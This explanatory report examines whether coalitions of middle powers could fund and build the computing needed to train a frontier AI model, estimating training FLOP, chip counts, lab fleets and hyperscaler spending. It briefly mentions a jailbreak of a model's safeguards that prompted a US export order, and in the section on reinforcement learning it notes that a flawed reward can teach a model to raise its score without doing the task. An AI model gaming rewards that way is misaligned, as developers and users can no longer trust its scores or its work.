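# Whether middle powers could pool enough resources to train frontier AI

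## The question and the units it is measured in

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date. American companies make the strongest ones, followed by Chinese companies. Most other countries buy access over the internet or download the models that some developers publish. Since 2025, researchers and officials have asked whether these countries could instead pool their money, computing power and electricity to train a frontier model. The answer depends mostly on how much such a model requires, how much the countries have, how much they could raise, and how far the frontier would have moved by the time they finished building.

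An American export order made the question urgent. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, less than three months after it had considered models of that class too disruptive for more than a handful of organisations to use. Only invited institutions could use a companion model, Mythos 5, which lacked some of Fable's safeguards. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched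 both models off for everybody and left its older models running.

The government did not detail its security concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learnt of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and objected that the technique had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. In late June the government cleared Mythos 5 for some users but kept Fable 5 unavailable. Fortune (2026) called the original order the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

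The episode lasted less than three weeks, and American customers lost the models too. Other governments were alarmed by how little they had to do with it. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that Washington had a domestic cybersecurity worry and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes the allies' loss of access as collateral damage. The "kill-switch" moment, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* calls it, gave Canada's government another reason to depend less on American technology, which it was already trying to do. Prime Minister Mark Carney had said at Davos in January that countries should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-center companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

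### Who the middle powers are

In this debate, a middle power is a country that has real AI assets, such as money, talent, chips or energy, but cannot sustain frontier development alone. The definition excludes the United States and China and has little to do with diplomatic rank. It closely follows the one in a memo by 29 researchers and policy specialists, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls the same countries "AI bridge powers".

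The calculations depend on which middle powers would join, which is a political guess. Leicht guesses that the EU, Canada and Australia could agree at short notice. These three form the core coalition. The wider coalition adds the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, which Leicht would invite but does not expect to join reliably, given their ties to Washington and their need for its security guarantees. The two coalitions differ in more than money. Europe brings the largest economy and tax base, and Canada and Australia have room and power for data centers. Britain would add researchers and a capable state, while Japan and South Korea hold positions in the semiconductor supply chain that the core cannot replace. The pool is the money, computing and electricity that members commit to one joint effort.

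Norway, Switzerland, India and the Gulf states also come up as candidates. The Gulf states are a complicated case because, as Chatham House points out, the United Arab Emirates relies on Nvidia and OpenAI for its giant data center.

### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build AI models. They first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. They then use this data to pretrain a neural network, which is in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. For text, the network predicts what comes next, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

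The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it useful, in large part through reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards good attempts at a task and penalises bad ones, and the model's weights are adjusted to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Grading can be automatic for mathematics and computer code, which allows training on a vast number of attempts. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or do a job. Recent models "reason" by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves the answers but requires more computing for each one.

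These stages overlap. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts for a grader to mark, and producing them is inference. Running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, is also inference, and these agents now write much of a laboratory's code. A coalition would therefore need a good deal of inference even if it never served a customer.

Developers can also use a shortcut called distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It is cheap and spreads capabilities quickly, but it needs a teacher that is already better, so it cannot by itself take a developer past the frontier.

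### FLOP, chips, gigawatts and dollars

Training compute is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a convenient round number for large models, is a hundred million billion billion operations.

Turning that count into chips and money takes one formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, use this version:

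cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip for one hour

The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that the industry uses as a benchmark, can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. In practice, chips achieve only a share of their peak, called utilisation, because they spend time waiting for data and for other chips. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning. At 25 percent utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours, or three months on about 52,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs around $225 million. Within Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining utilisation and rental prices ($1.50 to $3), the same run could cost anything from $120 million to $560 million. Training cost estimates are therefore best treated as order-of-magnitude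 figures, even when the FLOP count is right.

Laboratories use many kinds of chip, and a plain count can mislead because a current chip does the work of several older ones. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the industry had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

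Gigawatts measure the electric power a data center can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or a little over a kilowatt each, including cooling and other equipment. The conversion changes over time because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

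Capital spending, or capex, buys things that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment, while the cost of a training run covers only the part of their working life that the run uses. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost about $0.5 billion and the most expensive computing cluster $3 billion, though they advise treating these figures with caution. A country can rent computing power for roughly the smaller sum if someone will rent to it, but it needs the larger sum if it wants machines that nobody else can switch off.

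The frontier also moves. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing yields, and it rises as methods improve. Lag is how long a follower takes to reach a capability after the frontier does. A fast follower is a developer that aims to keep its lag short and steady without trying to eliminate it.

### Three things a coalition might be trying to build

"Training a frontier model" can refer to projects of very different size:

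1. One final training run: the computation that produces the released model, pretraining and post-training together.
2. One laboratory's research computing: everything it uses to develop models, which takes in experiments, failed runs, data generation and its own AI agents as well as the final runs.
3. One laboratory's whole fleet: its research computing plus the inference that serves its customers.

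OpenAI's spending shows roughly how much these measures differ. Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing, of which final training runs took roughly $500 million. The whole fleet costs even more and has grown fast. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's cloud computing bill at $16 billion in 2025.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short companion to the Oxford Martin memo, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. The comparison makes clear why countries might pool training but not inference, because writing a book costs the same however many people read it, while each country can print as many copies as it needs. But it leaves out the discarded drafts, the research computing that doesn't go into the final training run, which make up most of the expense. Final runs took about 10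 percent of research computing at OpenAI, and 12 and 23 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.

A newcomer might be able to skip some exploratory work by learning from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share spent on final training runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three companies. The amount of exploration a follower can avoid determines whether the coalition would pay closer to the cost of one final training run or ten times that.

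### Why the answers differ

People who disagree about feasibility have often priced different projects. In 2025 the EU announced €20 billion, about $23 billion, for AI computing. Chatham House compares this with the $500 billion of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center programme, and gets about 5 percent. But the same money would pay for three training runs at the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading run of 2028, or just about buy that year's leading cluster, which they project at $20.6 billion. The arithmetic is fair in all three comparisons, but they give quite different impressions of Europe's chances.

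The Oxford Martin memo gives the most hopeful answer, that a frontier model is feasible if the middle powers pool their resources. Abecassis and colleagues think that existing, planned and attainable computing would probably suffice to produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up with a moving frontier would probably take significantly more investment. The memo therefore makes a fairly confident case that middle powers could reach the frontier once, but a much weaker case that they could stay there, since that takes research computing year after year.

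Brookings wrote in September 2026 that no coalition can approach American spending "dollar for dollar". It measures that spending by the capital spending of the five hyperscalers, which it expects to exceed $700 billion in 2026. The statement is hard to dispute, but that sum is far bigger than any of the three targets. It also pays for cloud services to outside customers, the systems that choose advertisements and videos, and much else. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier laboratories together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A coalition could therefore spend far less than the hyperscalers and still match one laboratory.

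Leicht rejects both measures. He considers hyperscaler spending too high, because the project need not serve billions of people, and the price of a final training run far too low, because it omits the experiments and the coding agents. He guesses that the project would need about as much computing as one major American laboratory has scheduled, with less of it going to customers and perhaps more to research. He is therefore trying to estimate computing for research, but bases the amount on a laboratory's whole fleet. He thinks the project could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, but doubts that governments will ever pay that much.

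The Carnegie Endowment's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, October 2026) says the answer depends on how AI develops, especially on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", its term for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. When progress is fast and the premium is large, the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access, as it did in June. A country can get most of the benefit from a model someone else has paid to train if the premium is small.

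## How much computing a frontier model takes

The cost formula rests on a simpler one, which relates the size of a run to the chips and the time it takes:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × running time in seconds

A skilled team might reach 40 percent utilisation, at which an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs $140 million to $210 million. Finishing in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, or about 52,000 if utilisation is only 25 percent.

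This is a small cluster by the industry's standards. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and had built a cluster of 100,000 by the end of 2024.

Forty percent utilisation is good, above Denain and Wu's range for pretraining. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, because a model generates its attempts one fragment of text at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If half of the 10^26 operations went into reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, the run would take 174 million chip-hours, or 80,000 chips for the same 90 days, and cost $350 million to $520 million. Two runs with the same number of operations can therefore differ in cost by a factor of two or three.

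Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would reduce the number of chips needed. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. A developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation would need only 16,000 chips.

The rental price is harder to estimate because it depends on the length of the contract. One-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. Epoch AI uses an August 2025 survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put three-year contracts at $1.30 an hour. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year, which would take a three-year contract to about $1.70 an hour.

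A coalition renting 32,000 chips for three months would pay a higher hourly rate than a customer who signs for three years, and it might have to outbid the leading laboratories. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and for part of Colossus 2. Even if that part doubled the capacity, Anthropic would be paying nearly $2.90 an hour per H100 equivalent at the full price. An assumption of $3 is therefore safer than $2 for a large buyer in a hurry.

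### What Anthropic disclosed

Until recently, one could only guess whether 10^26 was the right size for the example. Hannah Ritchie (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. These include models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, who was responding to an OpenAI proposal to limit models by their pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text), attributes this to better methods. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier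 in future without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, clarified on social media that the number includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The number does not include experiments. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and 凤凰网 attributes this to the large amounts used for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

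Reinforcement learning thus appears both in what Anthropic counts and in what it leaves out. Most likely, Anthropic counts the reinforcement learning that shaped a released model but not the development of the methods and training tasks. It probably also leaves out synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes, though that is less clear.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. Anthropic releases models in several sizes, and Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 all went through post-training in the same batch. If the three smaller ones stayed under 10^26 and Fable went far over it, "most" would still be true. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong member who replied to backslashN, reads the claim this way. He thinks Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26, Opus 5.5 probably did too, and the frontier models below that threshold are some of the earlier Opus versions.

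The claim does not cover models that Anthropic has not released. Kaplan's charts include three of them, from August, September and November 2026. 凤凰网 reports that the November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale, scores 179.4. A coalition that matched the best public model would still be behind what Anthropic uses in-house.

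Developers also build new models from existing ones. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If Anthropic leaves the larger model's computing out of the smaller model's total, that total can be under 10^26 operations even though the smaller model depends on a much larger training run. A coalition without a model like Mythos 5 would have to train one or find a substitute. It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted 8-bit or 16-bit operations, which could change the number of chips needed by a factor of two.

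Anthropic had a reason to publish its training totals. 凤凰网 reports that since June the company has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold at which AI laws apply to large developers from 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's and New York's laws, to 10^25. The EU's AI Act already uses 10^25 for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Low training totals help Anthropic's case. But developers have to know these totals for regulatory reporting, as Ritchie points out, and a company would take a considerable risk by publishing a false one.

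### Why outsiders guessed higher

Kaplan says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. The usual method of estimation shows how that can happen:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Parameters are the model's weights, and active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token, since many large models use only some of their weights at a time. During training, each active parameter takes about two operations per token to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction.

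Outsiders don't know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on. Nesov infers the model's size from the price Anthropic charges for using it, with assumptions about profit margins and how efficiently the chips run, and then picks a plausible number of tokens per parameter. For the Opus 4 series, he had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 78 trillion tokens and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Kaplan's post, he moved to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP by the same formula. The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one, although its inputs are about as plausible.

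The guesses for the largest models are higher. *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong page, estimated, before the disclosure, that Mythos was among the first models large enough to make good use of 10^27 FLOP. The estimate is based on 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter. Nesov now uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027.

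These are inferences by one or two forum members, and the disclosure shows how far off such inferences can be. Estimating from cost, however, gives a similar result. Abecassis and colleagues put the most expensive run of 2025 at about $0.5 billion, which would buy 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation. A range of 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP is reasonable for the largest models of 2026, but nobody outside the laboratories can narrow it much.

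If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model near the frontier, as the disclosure suggests, several middle powers could pay for the final run out of an ordinary research budget. But that figure applies to Anthropic, which knows which data, model designs and training tasks work. A team that used the same amount of computing with older methods would get a weaker model. Nesov thinks that methods from 2026 could reduce the computing needed for a model of Fable 5's level from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to about 10^26. Anthropic found its methods by running experiments, which take far more computing than the final run.

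### What a laboratory runs besides the final model

Experiments use the most computing, and are the main reason OpenAI's final runs took only a tenth of its research computing in 2024. Researchers usually test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one, because many ideas fail and some work only at small scale. A hundred tests at one percent of the final run's size use as much computing as the final run.

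Computing limits how fast this work can go, however good the researchers are. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the two inputs as depending on each other: researchers without computing cannot find out which of their ideas work, and computing without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

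software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Under this formula, a coalition with as much research labour as a leading laboratory but a tenth of its research computing would improve its methods at about 35 percent of the laboratory's speed. To match the laboratory's speed by adding labour alone, it would need between six and seven times as much. The exponents are rough assumptions, and the formula leaves out what a follower can learn from others' publications. Still, it suggests that a shortage of computing would slow a coalition badly but not stop it.

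Some full-sized runs never become products. Training can become unstable, a design that did well in small tests can disappoint, or a better model can appear before the run ends. Sales of a company's one leading model therefore have to cover the cost of the runs it dropped. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's figures separate such runs from other research. A coalition with money for only one run could not try again if that run failed, so even the smallest of the three targets needs a reserve.

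Reinforcement learning has become too valuable to skip. In the data that Kaplan published, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. A third model, o3, has a very slightly lower loss and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3 but scores only 137. Most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 must therefore have come after pretraining, so a coalition could match a rival's pretraining and still end up with a much weaker model. This comparison doesn't show how much computing OpenAI spent on that improvement.

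Reinforcement learning also requires environments, which consist of tasks and graders. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), and a poorly designed reward in just one can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task as intended. Finding such faults takes more training runs.

Generating synthetic data can take more computing than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six, but developers filter what they generate. If they keep one solution in ten, each token they keep has taken 20 operations per active weight to generate, more than three times the computing needed to train on it when the generating model and the model being trained are the same size. Low hardware utilisation during generation widens the gap further. The ratio depends on how much the developer discards,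 which varies from task to task. It is easier to automatically reject a program that fails its tests than a mediocre essay.

AI agents are the newest use of computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives an idea of the scale, and the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR summarises the results in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). In August, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work and was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent, though it did none of it entirely on its own. It also writes over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems.

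These agents need chips to run on, and they also add to the demand for experiments. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has a strong incentive to expand its research computing in proportion, because otherwise researchers have to wait for chips to test their extra ideas.

Anthropic also found that safety research took 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development in the week from 13 to 20 July 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for auditing laboratories, also count idle computing, which includes spare machines, downtime and racks that have not started work. A coalition would pay for idle chips too, and probably for more of them than an experienced operator does.

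Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research computing in 2025, roughly half of its total computing bill. At the prices and utilisation of the worked example, $8 billion would pay for between 38 and 58 runs of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development overall that year, so more than half of it went on things other than computing, such as staff and data.

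### From one run to a whole laboratory

The 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI in May 2026 are more than fifty times the 32,000 chips of the example. In September it published estimates for five laboratories together, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Laboratory | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Multiple of a 32,000-chip cluster |
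|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 54 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 49 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 37 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 31 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 19 |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. Epoch AI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts that the company disclosed, which it now thinks most likely covers only the computing equipment and not cooling. It assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and divides the power by what each type draws. An H100 uses about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power. A GB200, which does the work of two and a half H100s, uses about 1,833. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, the result would be just over a million. But a separate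 calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which makes the higher estimate, based on power without cooling, more credible.

The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. The Anthropic figure comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies Google's five million H100 equivalents by the share already in operation, about 69 percent, and then by DeepMind's share of those, about 46 percent, which is largely a guess.

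Serving customers accounts for about half of the gap between OpenAI's fleet and the example cluster of 32,000 chips. Around 900,000 of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents went to research and development, which is still 28 times the size of that cluster. If final training runs took the same tenth of research computing as in 2024, they used about 90,000 H100 equivalents, or nearly three such clusters, and other research used the remaining 800,000 or so. Over a full year, 90,000 H100 equivalents could complete a single run of 10^27 FLOP or eleven runs of 10^26.

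The split understates total inference because it counts the inference used for agents and reinforcement learning as research. It also understates the computing needed to serve customers, because the 1.74 million probably excludes the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including those chips might raise the figure by up to a quarter.

A coalition that left serving customers to commercial cloud companies could therefore aim for about half of a laboratory's fleet. It would give up revenue from customers and conversations it could later use in training, which Dean and Larsen put in a separate category.

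Other laboratories seem to use about as much computing for research as OpenAI does. Epoch AI infers from Google's accounts, with low confidence, that DeepMind used on the order of a million H100 equivalents for research at the end of 2025. Most of Anthropic's computing expenses that year were for research and training, which suggests that it used at least 600,000 H100 equivalents for this work.

These figures show how much computing laboratories use, and they use as much as they can afford. The minimum needed to reach the frontier could be much lower. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024, Anthropic had about 209,000 H100 equivalents for research and customers together, and OpenAI had about 384,000. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 140.5 on its version of the capabilities index, just below the 142.5 of OpenAI's o1. Anthropic therefore came close to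 matching OpenAI with a little over half as much computing. But it already had an experienced team and had built several generations of models, advantages that a new coalition would lack.

The end-of-2025 estimates are also a year old, and the leading laboratories have been quadrupling their computing every year. In May, Epoch AI expected it to roughly quadruple again during 2026, which would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic to nearly 5 million by the end of the year.

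*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a study by Josh You for Epoch AI, finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would rent an average of 2.2 to 2.7 million H100 equivalents over the quarter at $1.70 to $2.10 per hour each, which is the 2025 contract price plus 30 percent. A fourfold annual increase from 1.19 million would have reached 2.8 million by the middle of the quarter, so Anthropic was growing at roughly the expected rate or a little more slowly. If it paid a premium for much of its capacity, as it may have at Colossus, it had fewer chips than this estimate.

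The late-2026 ranges run from a low estimate for Anthropic to the forecast for OpenAI. The ranges for research computing are based on the assumption that both companies still split their computing evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025. Fast-growing customer demand may have pushed the research share below half since then.

| Target | Firmest figure | Range for late 2026 | Multiple of a 32,000-chip cluster |
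|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run | Under 10^26 FLOP for most Claude models released in 2026 (Kaplan) | About 10^26 FLOP for a model near the frontier, perhaps 10^27 for the largest: 32,000 to 320,000 H100s for 90 days | 1–10 |
| One laboratory's research computing | 0.9 million H100 equivalents at OpenAI in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1–3.5 million H100 equivalents, all year | 30–110 |
| One laboratory's whole fleet | 1.74 million H100 equivalents at OpenAI, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2–7 million H100 equivalents, all year | 60–220 |

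## What American companies spend

Most frontier laboratories run on computers that a much larger company has paid for. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) estimates that four of these larger companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, will together have capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, based on the forecasts they gave investors in October. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

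| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026, in January | Guidance for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and the numbers there for Amazon and Google match Fitzgerald's. Spending by Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, would be additional.

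Some of the increase since January bought no extra computing. Amazon raised its budget by $20 billion and blamed the rising cost of memory, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Microsoft, by contrast, cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered.

The best forecast for 2027 is an average of analysts' estimates that Bloomberg compiled and Fortune (2026) reported in July. The average for the same four companies was about $724 billion in 2026, which is still within their guidance, and nearly $950 billion in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely. The companies have given no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 and Google expects a significant increase. It is unclear whether they can sustain this spending, since Amazon,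 Google and Meta all spent more cash in the third quarter than they took in.

### What the money buys

Amazon's accounts show most clearly that much of the total is unrelated to AI. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. The other $27.6 billion, nearly three times what Anthropic spent on computing that quarter, went to the rest of the company, including its large retail and delivery business. Some of the AWS spending is not for AI either, because AWS also sells ordinary storage, databases and web hosting.

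Google's spending is more concentrated on AI. It told investors that the vast majority of its spending went into technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. About 65 percent of that infrastructure spending paid for servers and networking equipment and 35 percent for data centers. At this ratio, a coalition buying $10 billion worth of servers and networking equipment would need about $5.4 billion more for data centers, including power and cooling. Google's data center share might be a little high for a one-off project, because a company growing this fast is always putting up buildings for chips it has not bought yet. Google also designs many of its own chips. A coalition would probably have to pay Nvidia's prices, which would make servers a larger part of the coalition's bill.

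The companies' financial results do not separate spending on training from spending on serving customers. Meta has given a hint about serving costs, telling investors that Muse, its AI agent for consumers, is for now "very compute-intensive to run" and that it hopes to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

Capital spending totals also omit some future commitments. Companies increasingly lease data centers that others build, and much of that expense appears in their accounts only later. EMARKETER reports that Meta had $279 billion in future data center leases by the middle of 2026, up from $183 billion a quarter earlier. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, and another $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations. The published totals therefore understate what these companies have promised to spend, even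 though they overstate what the companies are spending on AI this year.

### Why the total is a poor yardstick

The total includes much that a training project would not need, and it buys equipment that lasts for years. Google's servers generally have a useful life of six years, and its data centers seven to forty. If all four companies split their spending as Google does, their 2026 purchases come to about $475 billion in servers and networks and $255 billion in data centers. Spreading the first amount over six years and the second over, say, twenty gives a little over $90 billion a year, before electricity and staff. A frontier laboratory would want new chips sooner than every six years, so its yearly cost would be higher, but still well below the total.

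Adding the laboratories' spending to the hyperscalers' would count some costs twice. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon or Google, the purchase of those chips is already in Amazon's or Google's capital spending.

A coalition would be bidding for the same chips and memory as four companies that together spend more than $2 billion a day. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

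A single laboratory's computing bill is a much better measure of the project itself. It covers one organisation's yearly cost and can be divided into research and serving customers. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to hyperscalers and have no separate public accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power, and Anthropic's bill has been public since the autumn of 2026.

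### What the laboratories pay

Anthropic had to disclose its finances to sell shares on the stock market. It filed its first prospectus in October 2026 and updated it on 2 November with its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, explains that most of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of Anthropic's convertible notes, a kind of loan that turns into shares.

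Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations and to $5 billion of computing rented under short-term contracts. It said this computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. The short-term contracts made up about half of the nearly $10 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter. This is the best evidence so far of what it costs to rent computing at short notice. Anthropic is a large customer with long-standing supplier relationships, so a coalition that wanted chips within months could hardly expect better terms.

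Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The figure depends a good deal on what one includes. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion, based on the October prospectus, while other readers of the same document got about $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the November total of $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

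The $895 billion in payments stretches over as much as two decades, so it isn't comparable to a government's annual budget. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that $70 billion is due in the next 12 months, which is a better figure for a yearly comparison. That averages $17.5 billion a quarter, about 75 percent more than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. The actual bill could be higher, because the $70 billion covers only what the company has already signed for.

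One of the largest contracts is Anthropic's Colossus deal with SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). SpaceX had capacity to rent out because it had struggled to use Colossus 1 itself. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that connection delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to link the site to SpaceX's other data centers.

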